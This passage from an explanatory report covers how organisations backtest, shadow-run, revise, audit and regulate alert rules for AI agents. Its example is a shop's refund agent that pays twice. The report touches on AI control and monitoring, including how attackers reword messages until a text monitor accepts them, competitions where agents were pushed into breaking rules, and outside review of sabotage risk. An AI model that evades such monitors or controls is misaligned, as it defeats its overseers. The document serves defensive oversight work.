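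The team exempts pairs of payments for different items, and pairs for one item that go to different cards and together don't exceed its price. It doesn't exempt every pair that adds up to no more than the price of the order, because that would have hidden 15 of the 22 real cases. For example, suppose a customer buys a $30 lamp and a $45 kettle and returns only the lamp. If the agent refunds the lamp twice, the total is $60, which is less than the $75 the customer paid, so the duplicate would be ignored.

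| Version of the rule | Alerts in September | Real double payments caught (of 24) | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No exemptions | 510 | 22 | 4.3% |
| With both exemptions | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| With both exemptions and a 72-hour window | 54 | 23 | 43% |

The exemptions cause the alert to miss one real case, in which the agent had recorded the second payment under the wrong item. The alert also misses two cases in which the agent paid again when the customer wrote back two days later, outside the 24-hour window. A 72-hour window would catch both but add 19 false alerts, so the team keeps the 24-hour window and uses a monthly comparison of payments and orders to find late cases.

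Backtesting can save a lot of time when there are many rules. Airbnb's *It Wasn’t a Culture Problem* describes how the company manages 300,000 alerts on its ordinary software. Engineers used to test a new alert by running it beside the old one for weeks, and they often left noisy alerts alone because a change might lose a useful signal. Airbnb then built a system that simulates proposed alerts on past data and shows when each would have fired. Changes that had taken a month now take an afternoon, and Airbnb says it has cut alert noise by 90%. Airbnb doesn't say how many real problems the remaining alerts miss, so the 90% is evidence that staff have less work, but it doesn't show whether detection improved.

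Airbnb's account also describes ways a backtest can mislead. Common charting tools show thinned-out data, which can hide a short spike that would have set off the live alert. Some alerts also depend on a value that another rule calculates, and Airbnb's simulator doesn't recalculate that value when the other rule changes. For agents, a backtest also can't show what the agent would have done after an alert, because the stored run continued without one.

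### Running the rule in shadow mode

In shadow mode, a new rule runs on live traffic while the system records its alerts but doesn't act on them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how this works for rules that allow or block an agent's tool calls. The system evaluates every request against both the active rules and the trial rules, but only the active ones decide what happens. It separately counts the requests that a trial rule matched and the requests for which that rule would have changed the decision. If a trial rule matches a request that another rule already blocks, the request adds only to the first count.

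AWS treats a sustained zero in the second count as the main sign that a rule is safe to switch on, because the rule wouldn't block any current traffic. But a broken rule would also produce a zero, so the shop's team stages two double payments on test orders during the trial and confirms that the log contains both. AWS also reports the number of evaluations that the system could not complete, which the team should check before trusting a low count.

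For trial rules that use a confidence score instead of a simple count, AWS suggests collecting scores over days or weeks of normal traffic. If the team has no labelled examples, it can classify a sample of high, medium and low scores by hand, then set the threshold by weighing the consequences of false alerts against those of missed failures.

The shop runs its rule in shadow mode from 1 to 14 October. Based on the backtest, the team expects about 15 alerts, but it gets 26, of which nine are real double payments and 17 are false. Twelve of the false alerts come from a promotion in which the shop refunds delivery charges as a separate payment with no item number. The promotion started on 1 October, so these refunds couldn't have appeared in September's traces. The team exempts one delivery refund per order until the promotion ends on 31 December. With this exemption, the rule would have produced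 14 alerts in shadow mode.

Failures still do damage during a shadow period. The shop can ask the nine customers for its money back, but two weeks of observation would be too long for an agent that might leak medical records. An organisation can restrict such an agent first and test the rule afterwards. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models while it strengthened its defences, then resumed them with additional controls.

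### Letting the rule pause the agent

The rule fires only after the second payment has been sent, so the team has to work out what an intervention could still prevent. In September, 18 of the 24 double payments happened on the two days when the payment service was slow, nine on each day. If the first alert on each of those days had stopped all refunds until the service recovered, it could have prevented up to 16 of the 18.

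The team therefore sets the rule to pause the refund agent and phone the engineer on duty. The shop pays about 3.5 refunds a minute, so a 20-minute pause delays about 70. Most customers won't notice, and the backtest suggests only about 12 unnecessary pauses a month. Pausing would be a poor choice for an agent that answers urgent calls. The pause must also hold refunds already in the queue, since the shop's earlier drill showed that they go out even after someone suspends the agent.

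An intervention can change how an agent behaves, which neither a backtest nor shadow mode can reveal. Li tested a guard, software that checked whether an action had already happened before letting the agent repeat it. The model received a notice from the guard describing this check. GPT-6 Sol then asked a person for help in 3% of the runs where the original request was still on its way, down from 12% without the guard, and its rate of repeated actions rose from 50% to 71%. The model apparently relied on a check that couldn't detect late requests. For a much weaker model, the same guard raised the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 59% to 76%. The shop should therefore test the agent and the new rule together, and the pause message shouldn't promise that the system will catch every double payment.

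### Retesting with variants of the failure

The team now stages the original failure again and confirms that the agent pauses. This test shows only that the rule handles the case it was written for. From Li's list of faults, the team can draw several variants that look alike to the agent but leave the customer with different amounts of money.

| Variant | What should happen |
| --- | --- |
| The service pays, but its reply is lost | Alert if the agent pays again |
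| The service never receives the request | No alert, because a retry is correct |
| The payment goes through 90 seconds after the timeout | Alert if the agent has paid again in the meantime |
| The service reports an error although it has paid | Alert if the agent pays again |
| The service carries out one request twice | Alert, although the agent made no mistake |
| A group of refunds stops halfway | Alert if the agent repeats those already paid |

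A rule based on the trace would miss the fifth variant because the trace shows only one request and one normal reply. In Li's tests, even the strongest models ended up with repeated actions in 74% of such runs, because they received no sign of a problem. The shop's rule catches this variant by checking the payment records.

The second variant tests for false alerts. Without it, the team might approve a rule that pauses the agent after every retry. In the other variants, the agent may not make the mistake every time, so the team also feeds the monitor a prepared record with two payments.

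### When a policy fits its own tests too closely

The shop's rule reached 64% precision in September, but the team had written its exemptions by looking at September's false alerts. On new traffic in October, only nine of the same version's 26 alerts were real, a precision of 35%. The rule was overfitted, meaning it had adapted to peculiarities of the data used to develop it. The delivery exemption raises October's precision to 64%, but the team wrote that exemption by looking at October's false alerts. They can only measure how well the revised rule works on November's traffic.

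Detection tests have the same problem. If a team repeats the same 12 scenarios and adjusts the rule until it catches them all, a perfect score mostly shows that the team kept adjusting. The remedy is to have someone who hasn't worked on the rule write some of the scenarios, which the team sees and runs only when it believes the rule is finished.

At the shop, a member of the payments team writes six such scenarios. The rule catches all 12 familiar scenarios but only four of the six new ones. In one miss, the agent makes the second payment as store credit, which the rule doesn't count as a payment. In the other, the shop has sent a replacement under a new order number, and the agent refunds both orders. Six scenarios are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they expose two gaps that nobody had considered. Once the team has fixed the rule for the two missed scenarios, it moves them to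 the familiar set and the colleague writes new ones. Otherwise the team would gradually fit the rule to the unseen set too.

The unseen scenarios should differ in substance, since near-copies add little. Some tests should also vary only the wording, because agents can react strongly to small changes. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested what models would choose to do after a timeout when retrying with the original key was safe. The prompt also showed an invalid second key. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

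Liu and colleagues used only four tasks and chose the phrasings themselves, and "recovery key" does suggest that the key is meant for recovery. Still, a team that tested Luna with just one of these labels would have badly misjudged it. The study also shows why a test shouldn't count only double payments. In 11 of the 40 decisions with the misleading label, Luna retried with the invalid key. That does no harm if the original request never went through, so a dangerous choice would have passed a test of that situation alone.

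### Change control

An alerting policy changes often, and a careless edit can switch off protection without anyone noticing. Industrial plants guard against this with management of change, the stage of the ISA-18.2 alarm standard in which staff review and approve each change in advance. The standard's target is zero unauthorised changes. According to ProcessOnline's *Improving alarm management with ISA-18.2* (2014), the control system should also automatically record the old value, the new value, the time and the person who made the change. Staff then update a master list of approved settings and regularly compare it with the settings in use.

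ProcessOnline describes an alarm limit changed from 10.0 to 99.99. The alarm still appears in every list, but it may never sound again. Similar mistakes are possible in agent systems. In AWS's system, one setting puts a single rule into shadow mode, and another with the same name does so for the whole set. Using the second by mistake stops every rule from blocking anything, although each rule still shows as active. Comparing the live settings with the approved version would reveal the mistake.

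Software teams can keep alert rules in files with a version history, as they do with program code. Elastic's *Validate and test rules* describes automatic checks of a rule's format and logic before release, and a separate space where staff can review its alerts without disturbing the live system. The shop's entry for its new rule might read as follows:

> Version 15, dated 20 October, adds an alert for two payments on one order within 24 hours and pauses the refund agent. The refund team proposed the change because of 24 double refunds in September, and the head of payments approved it. The alert misses a second payment made more than 24 hours after the first. Returning the rule to shadow mode undoes the change. The exemption for delivery refunds ends on 31 December.

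Each rule change should have a named approver who is accountable for the result and didn't write the rule. The reason for the change should be written down, because a later auditor may otherwise see only a rule that rarely fires and remove it. Staff should also be able to undo the change quickly without deleting the rule. AWS's system lets them return an active rule to shadow mode, where it stops blocking requests but still records what it would have done.

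An expiry date keeps a temporary exemption from becoming permanent. If the shop extends its promotion into January, the false alerts will return until someone renews the exemption. That is less harmful than a forgotten exemption, which would let the agent pay a second refund labelled as a delivery charge on any order, indefinitely. Exemptions for lasting features of the business, such as returns of separate items, also need an expiry date, though it can be a year away. When it arrives, the owner checks whether the exemption still matches how the shop pays refunds.

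Some edits need more scrutiny than others. IMDA suggests three levels of review for changes to agent systems after a defined trigger, such as a model update. Its examples mostly concern the agents, but the levels can also apply to alerts.

| Level of review | IMDA's example | Comparable change to alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lighter review | Refining a prompt | Clearer wording in an alert message |
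| Full governance review | Updating a model or adjusting an agent's autonomy | A new rule, threshold or exemption |
| Immediate new risk assessment | A change that affects high-stakes decisions | Removing the only rule that covers payments |

The level should depend on what the change could do, not on the size of the edit. Changing a limit from 10.0 to 99.99 is a tiny edit, but it belongs in the bottom row if the alarm protects something vital. In Control Global, Sands says changes should go through the same steps as the original alarms, including deciding whether an alarm is needed at all.

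Approval in advance can be too slow during an incident, so an organisation can let the engineer on duty tighten a rule or pause an agent immediately and have the change reviewed the next day. Loosening a rule should still wait for approval, because a tired engineer is tempted to silence a noisy alert.

### Whether a fixed policy can ever be complete

A policy that passes its unseen scenarios can still miss a new attack. NIST scientist Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that this is unavoidable for any fixed set of guardrails. The paper, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, counts monitoring, anomaly detection and audit trails as guardrails, so the argument is meant to cover alert rules too.

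The paper builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses a later version of it by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The proof imagines a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text, so there are infinitely many forbidden prompts.
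2. Only finitely many programs have a length of n bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts x, it is therefore true that "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
3. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some x. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that x.
4. The search program has to store the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed set of instructions. For a large n, it is shorter than n bits. But it outputs x, which contradicts the statement that the checker has just verified.

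The checker can therefore never verify such a statement, even though many are true. Formally, for every checker C there is a true statement T such that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every proof p. The paper also gives a version for real models, which accept only prompts of limited length, and adds that the limits are too large for anyone to test every possible prompt.

The proof does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement the checker can't verify is about the length of the programs that produce a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. The policy also already blocks the prompts in the proof. And a finite policy can stop every attack with a single rule that blocks all prompts, although this makes the system useless.

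The conclusion is still plausible for systems that have to answer legitimate requests, because people can phrase the same harmful request in endless ways. Experiments support the conclusion better than the theorem does. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attackers eventually got nearly every agent to break its rules, although only a few per cent of their attempts worked.

The argument matters most for alerts that rely on a monitor judging text, because an attacker can reword a message until the monitor accepts it. Rewording doesn't help against the shop's refund rule, because the second payment appears in the records regardless of what anyone wrote to the agent. The attacker would have to steal in a different way, such as by getting one large refund instead of two small ones. The double refunds in September involved no attacker, so the paper has no bearing on whether a rule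 can catch them.

The theorem also doesn't give a detection rate. A monitor is imperfect in the theorem's sense whether it misses one attack in a million or half of them, so an organisation still has to measure how often its own monitor misses attacks. Updating the policy is still worthwhile, as Vassilev points out, because the proof doesn't give attackers a way to find a prompt that works, and a prompt that got past the old rules may fail against the new ones.

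In NIST's announcement of the paper, Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks with red teams, continuously updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have. The shop could limit the damage by capping the refund agent's total daily payouts. The payment service would enforce the cap even if every alert failed.

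## How often to test, who should do it, and what standards and laws require

Alerting policies go out of date, so an organisation has to decide when to test them again and who should do it. Laws and standards set minimum intervals, but most of them cover security tests in general, and only a few mention alerts.

### Reviews by calendar and reviews after events

An organisation can review its policy on fixed dates, or when something happens that may have made it out of date. IMDA recommends both regular audits and reviews started by certain triggers. It doesn't specify how often the regular audits should happen. The table lists IMDA's four types of trigger, with examples from the online shop.

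| Trigger | IMDA's examples | Example from the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | Model update, modified tool | The payment service starts to offer store credit |
| Environmental | Shift in the agent's domain, change in the business | The shop begins selling to companies as well as individuals |
| Performance | Anomalous behaviour, degraded performance | The share of false refund alerts doubles in a week |
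| Regulatory | Change in compliance requirements | A new law gives customers longer to return goods |

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, gives a longer list of triggers in its July 2026 response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. That consultation report is by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's triggers include near misses and changes to an agent's permissions or memory, to its monitoring and logging, and to the number or type of customers. In its own standard for agents, AIUC gives the example of a change that moves test results by 10% in either direction. Improvements count because an agent that works differently may also fail in new ways.

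Some triggers call for only a partial review. AIUC prefers to reassess only what a change affects, provided the organisation can show that the rest is unaffected. When the payment service adds store credit, the shop should repeat its tests for double refunds, but it can probably skip the tests of how the agent answers questions about delivery times.

Reviews after events work only if somebody notices the event. Nobody at Anthropic knew that its test environment was connected to the internet, so no event would have prompted a review there. Performance triggers also depend partly on the monitors under review, so the shop should treat a sudden drop in alerts as a trigger, just like a sudden rise.

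Reviewing the policy only on a fixed schedule can leave known changes unexamined for months. If the shop reviews its policy every January and changes the agent's model in February, a gap can stay open for eleven months. It makes sense to combine scheduled reviews with quick, narrow ones triggered by events, so that the scheduled reviews catch changes that nobody noticed.

### What practitioners told NIST

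Practitioners haven't agreed on how often to test. For their NIST report, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the largest had 157 participants. (The report puts the total at over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. The team also reviewed published work, starting with 23 papers and ending with 87.

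Rao and colleagues list several open questions about timing. Participants asked what the right frequency was, whether dates or events should determine it, and whether "continuous" monitoring really has to be continuous. Some asked how often to re-evaluate a system, and one paper in the review asked when an organisation can stop, for example after it withdraws a model.

The report is good evidence that experts were unsure, but it can't show which interval works best. Finding that out would require comparing organisations that test at different intervals and counting the failures each one misses. The literature search ended in June 2025, so it couldn't include the agent incidents of 2026.

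### A simple model of the best interval

A small calculation can at least show what the interval depends on. It is an illustration, not an established rule for AI agents.

Suppose a review costs c, new gaps in the alerting policy appear at an average rate of λ per month, and each gap costs h per month until a review finds it. If the organisation holds a review every T months, a gap that appears at a random moment waits T/2 months on average. The gaps therefore cost λ × h × T/2 per month, and the reviews cost c/T per month. The total monthly cost is

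> K = c/T + λhT/2

A longer interval makes the reviews cheaper and the gaps more expensive. The total is lowest where a small change in T makes no difference to it, which means that its derivative is zero:

> −c/T² + λh/2 = 0, so T = √(2c ÷ (λh))

If a review costs $20,000, one gap appears each month and each gap costs $5,000 a month, the best interval is √8, or about 2.8 months. The table compares it with other intervals.

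| Interval | Monthly cost of reviews | Monthly cost of gaps | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | $20,000 | $2,500 | $22,500 |
| 2.8 months | $7,100 | $7,000 | $14,100 |
| 6 months | $3,300 | $15,000 | $18,300 |
| 12 months | $1,700 | $30,000 | $31,700 |

Total cost changes little when the interval is close to the best value. Any interval from two to four months costs at most $15,000 a month, so the shop could hold a review every quarter. This helps because few organisations know λ or h precisely. If the shop's estimate of h is a quarter of the true value, its interval will be twice as long as it should be, but its total cost will be only 25% higher than necessary.

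Several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic, and some make the recommended interval too short while others make it too long. Gaps don't appear at a steady rate, because many arrive with a new AI model or tool. If reviews after such events catch three quarters of the gaps, the calendar reviews have to find only one gap every four months, and their best interval doubles to about 5.7 months.

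The model also assumes that a review finds every gap. If each review has only a 50% chance of finding a given gap, the average wait rises from T/2 to 3T/2, and the best interval falls to about 1.6 months. But a reviewer who never reads refund traces will miss the same refund problem every time, so the organisation needs a different reviewer or method rather than more frequent reviews.

For dangerous agents, the formula's least realistic assumption is that a gap does the same harm every month. A gap that lets an agent leak medical records may do no harm for a year and then ruin the organisation in an afternoon. Average monthly harm is a poor guide to such a risk, and the organisation should limit what the agent can do instead of relying on the next review. On the other hand, customers' complaints may reveal some gaps early, in which case the value of frequent reviews is less than the formula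 gives.

Different kinds of review have different costs. Suppose the shop has automated tests that cost $200 to run and can find a quarter of the new gaps. With c = $200 and λ = 0.25, the best interval for these tests is about 17 days, so the shop shouldn't wait for its quarterly review to run them.

### Different intervals for different tests

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) also argue for several audit intervals in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, a paper about companies that develop the most advanced models. They sort audits by how quickly the findings go out of date. An internal audit function checks an organisation's controls from within and reports to the board.

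Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because new attacks and model versions appear all the time. Findings about the surrounding systems, such as logging, monitoring and incident response, stay valid longer, and findings about governance, such as who has the authority to stop a release, stay valid longest. An alerting policy has parts in all three groups. For example, a monitor's ability to recognise an attack can change with the next model update, while the rule about who is allowed to suspend an agent may stay the same for years.

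According to Gomez and colleagues, auditors in most industries review high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association, requires auditors to reassess the organisation's risks at least once a year and recommends looking at the audit plan every quarter, but it sets no fixed intervals for individual areas. An organisation can therefore change what it audits next without auditing everything more often.

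The computing power used to train AI models doubles about every six months, and Gomez and colleagues consider yearly audits too slow for the riskiest parts of an AI developer. They also warn against auditing everything quarterly, because a formal audit can take weeks and the engineers who answer the auditors' questions are often the ones who keep the system safe. They suggest quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas or after a serious incident, and faster, narrower reviews for unexpected problems.

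Those faster reviews still take six to eight weeks, which is far too long if a model upgrade has disabled an alert, so the team has to repeat its stored tests before the upgrade goes live. Gomez and colleagues also discuss continuous auditing, in which software constantly checks the controls. This finds problems quickly and requires less work from staff, but someone has to check that software.

The paper's ratings are reasoned judgements, and nobody has measured how quickly audit findings about agents go out of date. An online shop also changes more slowly than an AI developer. However, the shop gets its model from such a developer, so part of its system changes at the developer's pace. A reasonable schedule for the shop might look like this:

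| When | What the shop does |
| --- | --- |
| Every week | Software stages one failure for each important rule and checks that the alert arrives |
| Every month | Staff read a sample of runs that raised no alert, and compare payments with orders |
| Every quarter | The team tests new failure scenarios and reviews every rule, exemption and disabled alert |
| Every year | The shop holds an unannounced drill and a red-team exercise, and someone independent audits the whole policy |
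| Before a change of model, tool or permission | The team repeats the stored tests on the changed system |
| After an incident or near miss | The team checks why the alerts did or didn't work, and looks for the same gap elsewhere |

The monthly reading could be more frequent for an agent that handles many requests without human review. Dayos, for instance, checks its automated IT tickets every two weeks.

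### What the law requires

Few laws deal with alerts in any detail. The clearest exception is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 10 requires these firms to set alert thresholds and criteria for starting an incident response, to alert the responsible staff automatically, and to test their detection mechanisms regularly. DORA covers the firms' computer systems in general, so these requirements apply to a bank's AI agents even though the law doesn't single them out.

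Other articles say how often some reviews and tests must take place. The table leaves out the lighter rules for very small firms.

| Duty under DORA | Minimum frequency | Who does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review the framework for managing technology risks (Article 6) | Every year, and after major incidents | The firm |
| Test all systems that support critical or important functions (Article 24) | Every year | Independent testers, who may be employees |
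| Carry out a threat-led penetration test (Article 26) | Every three years, for firms that the authorities select | External testers, or employees under certain conditions |

A threat-led penetration test is a red-team exercise that imitates the methods of real attackers. Testers attack the firm's live systems, and the staff who defend those systems don't know about the test. Under rules that the European Commission adopted in 2025, the attack phase must last at least 12 weeks. If a firm uses its own employees as testers, it must hire outsiders for every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use outsiders.

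A bank could introduce an agent, change its model several times and retire it in the three years between two such tests. The authorities can require more frequent tests, but for most agents the yearly tests and the duty to test detection are more useful. Even the yearly tests apply only to agents that support a critical or important function. DORA doesn't apply to the online shop, which isn't a financial firm, but it probably applies to the shop's payment service if that company operates in the EU.

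The EU's AI Act requires monitoring of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the organisation has reason to believe that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe ones sooner.

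None of these articles sets an interval for audits or requires failure simulations. A provider has to choose the interval in its monitoring plan and be able to justify it. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk category, and the shop's refund agent almost certainly does.

An EU amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

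The AI Act indirectly affects the timing of audits. Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If a bank keeps them for only that long and holds one audit a year, half of the year's records will be gone by the time of the audit. The bank would need to hold audits more often or keep its logs for longer.

Australia has a separate standard for its government agencies, in which the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28* says that they "must" test their safety measures with failure testing and fault injection, and "should" carry out red-team testing. This is unusual because most standards emphasise attacks. An agency that followed only those standards could test its agents against malicious prompts without finding out how they respond to ordinary faults, such as a database returning only half the rows.

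### What voluntary standards require

Outside these areas, most requirements come from voluntary standards, which companies often adopt because their customers want proof that an agent is safe. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, is specifically about agents. HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, has requirements for AI systems in general. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and startiso's training course *Module 5* describes its certification cycle. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* explain how to audit companies that build applications with AI.

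| Standard | What it requires and how often | Who does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIUC-1 | Tests of the agent at least every three months, and a review of controls every year; the certificate lasts 12 months | AIUC tests the agent, and accredited outside auditors review the controls |
| HITRUST | Security assessment before using a new model, before using new or significantly changed infrastructure, and at least every year | The organisation |
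| ISO/IEC 42001 | Surveillance audits in the first and second years, then recertification; the certificate lasts three years | A certification body |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Audit at least every 12 months, and after significant changes or when new risks emerge | Independent auditors |

*What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, is the source for how long an AIUC-1 certificate lasts. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) also describes quarterly red-teaming combined with yearly reviews, in its announcement that certified companies can show the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry.

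AIUC-1 has the shortest intervals in the table. Its quarterly tests cover attacks on the agent, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's purpose, invented information, misuse of tools, and any other risks the organisation has identified. Under the July 2026 version, organisations should also review quarterly how well they detect attacks, update their detection rules for new techniques, and look for patterns in past incidents. These reviews and updates come close to the cycle of audit and revision that an alerting policy needs.

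But it applies only to alerts about attacks. AIUC lists two other relevant requirements as optional, so a company could hold a certificate without meeting either: an alerting system that flags high-risk outputs for human review, and ongoing monitoring by risk category. The test of tool use covers unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions outside the agent's scope. That description doesn't include a payment service that pays twice or reports success without paying.

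The standard also changes every quarter, according to Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor. This helps it keep up with new attacks, but two certificates issued six months apart may not mean the same thing. A customer should ask which version the auditor used and which optional requirements the company chose.

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents. Its insurance business gives it some reason to be strict, since a failure could lead to a claim, but it also benefits when more companies seek certificates. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that if many companies rely on a few assessors or testing methods, they may all share the same false confidence. Other firms review the controls. One is the British standards body BSI, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. BSI also certifies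 organisations under ISO/IEC 42001.

HITRUST's rule combines scheduled assessments with assessments triggered by events. An organisation must do the assessment before it starts using a new model, so that it can find gaps before they cause harm. HITRUST separately requires organisations that produce their own models to consider whether the training of those models needs more protection against attacks, at least every six months and after a security incident.

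ISO/IEC 42001 is less specific about technical tests because it covers how an organisation manages AI, not how one agent performs. It requires internal audits "at planned intervals", which the organisation chooses. An auditor can confirm that the organisation has a procedure for reviewing its alerts and that staff follow it, without checking whether any alert fires. The certificate is therefore useful evidence that someone is responsible for the policy, but little evidence of the detection rate.

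A product's certificate also doesn't prove that a customer has set it up safely. AIUC itself argues that an organisation must assess the complete system, including its data connections, tools, permissions and human approvals. Suppose the shop buys a certified refund agent and connects it to a payment service with no spending limit. The vendor may have tested the agent only with a $200 limit, in which case the tests don't show what happens without one.

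The shop can still get more out of tests that a standard already requires. It can ask the outside testers for the exact time of each attack and compare those times with its own alert log. If only 25 of 40 attempts raised an alert, the shop learns something about its detection rate at almost no extra cost. Without this comparison, a report that the agent refused all 40 attempts would not show that 15 went unnoticed.

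### Auditors inside and outside the organisation

An auditor needs good access to the system and enough independence to report bad news. Employees usually have better access but less independence than outsiders.

Gomez and colleagues describe the advantages of an in-house team. Employees know the system and can follow a problem over several years to see whether a repair has lasted. They can study sensitive records without taking them out of the organisation, and managers can move them to a new problem quickly. An in-house team is particularly useful for auditing alerts, because an auditor may need to read customers' messages in the traces and ask the engineer on duty why an alert went unanswered.

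The main objection is that the organisation is auditing itself. An employee may hesitate to criticise a manager's favourite project, and outsiders may doubt a favourable report even if it is honest. The people who understand a monitor best are often the ones who built it, so they may end up auditing their own work. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before staff who move to the audit team can review controls they helped to design. They also want the auditors to report to the board and to have no incentives linked to a product's release.

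External auditors bring experience from other companies and can start sooner if the organisation has no audit team yet. But they have their own conflicts of interest, because a firm that also sells consulting or monitoring software may not want to upset a customer. They also know less about how the staff work. As the British bank Monzo grew, it went from using an outside firm for all its internal audits in 2018 to sharing the work with outside specialists, and by 2024 it had a largely in-house team.

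Auditors of either kind need more than documents. They have to see incident records and traces, talk to staff and, ideally, watch a drill. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies but didn't fix known vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2017. Similarly, the shop's runbook didn't mention the missing permission that staff discovered during the drill.

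AIUC advises auditors to rely on records of what an agent did, such as tool calls, permissions and approvals, and to treat the model's account of its reasoning as unverified. That is sensible when judging whether an alert should have fired. But the reasoning can still point an auditor to a problem, as it did in one of the Anthropic incidents, so the organisation should keep it.

Gomez and colleagues favour having an employee head the audit function and bring in outside specialists for particular tasks. The employee can give the specialists only the information they need, and their involvement makes the results more credible. The disadvantage is having to agree on who owns each finding and who checks the repair. The paper bases its comparison on professional standards and a few examples, and has no data on which arrangement finds more problems.

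In a simple mixed arrangement, a shop employee who doesn't work on the agents could lead the quarterly review, and an outside firm could run the yearly red-team exercise. The firm would also provide a check on the quarterly reviews, since it might find gaps that several of them had missed.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Large AI developers have begun to give outsiders the kind of access that employees have. At workshops that Rao and colleagues held in 2025, one participant had complained that outside evaluations were often one-off events. Access was also limited when METR reviewed an Anthropic report that year on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR relied mainly on the company's answers to a list of assumptions rather than directly inspecting the sensitive evidence.

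In October 2026, after METR's three-week exercise against its monitoring systems, Anthropic gave six METR staff much broader access, similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*. The update compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

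OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
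| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Control over reports | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |

These terms address the usual weakness of outside auditors, which is that they see too little. They also protect the evaluators' independence better than an ordinary consulting contract, under which the client may own the report. But the comparison with bank examiners is too generous, because examiners have legal powers and a bank can't ask them to leave. Anthropic invited METR, and a company that dislikes a report could decline to renew the arrangement.

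Even a narrow right to redact can keep important evidence from readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimated how much faster the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers speed up their work. METR could still publish its conclusion, and it said publicly that one of Anthropic's risk reports had understated the acceleration. This showed that METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic, but readers could not check much of the evidence for themselves.

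A company also has good reason to redact some details of an alerting policy, because an attacker who knew the exact threshold for an alert could stay just below it. For the same reason, the company can be justified in delaying a report until it has repaired a newly discovered gap. The evaluator can usually still publish the number of tests, how many raised an alert and how long someone took to respond, since these figures reveal little about how to avoid detection.

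An organisation that hires an outside evaluator should agree in the contract, before work begins, which records the evaluator can see, what the organisation may redact and how long it may delay a report. The contract should also let the evaluator give the full findings to the board without approval from the team that runs the agents. This matters even for a company like the shop, which may never publish the report, because otherwise the people who wrote the alert rules would decide who is told that the rules don't work.
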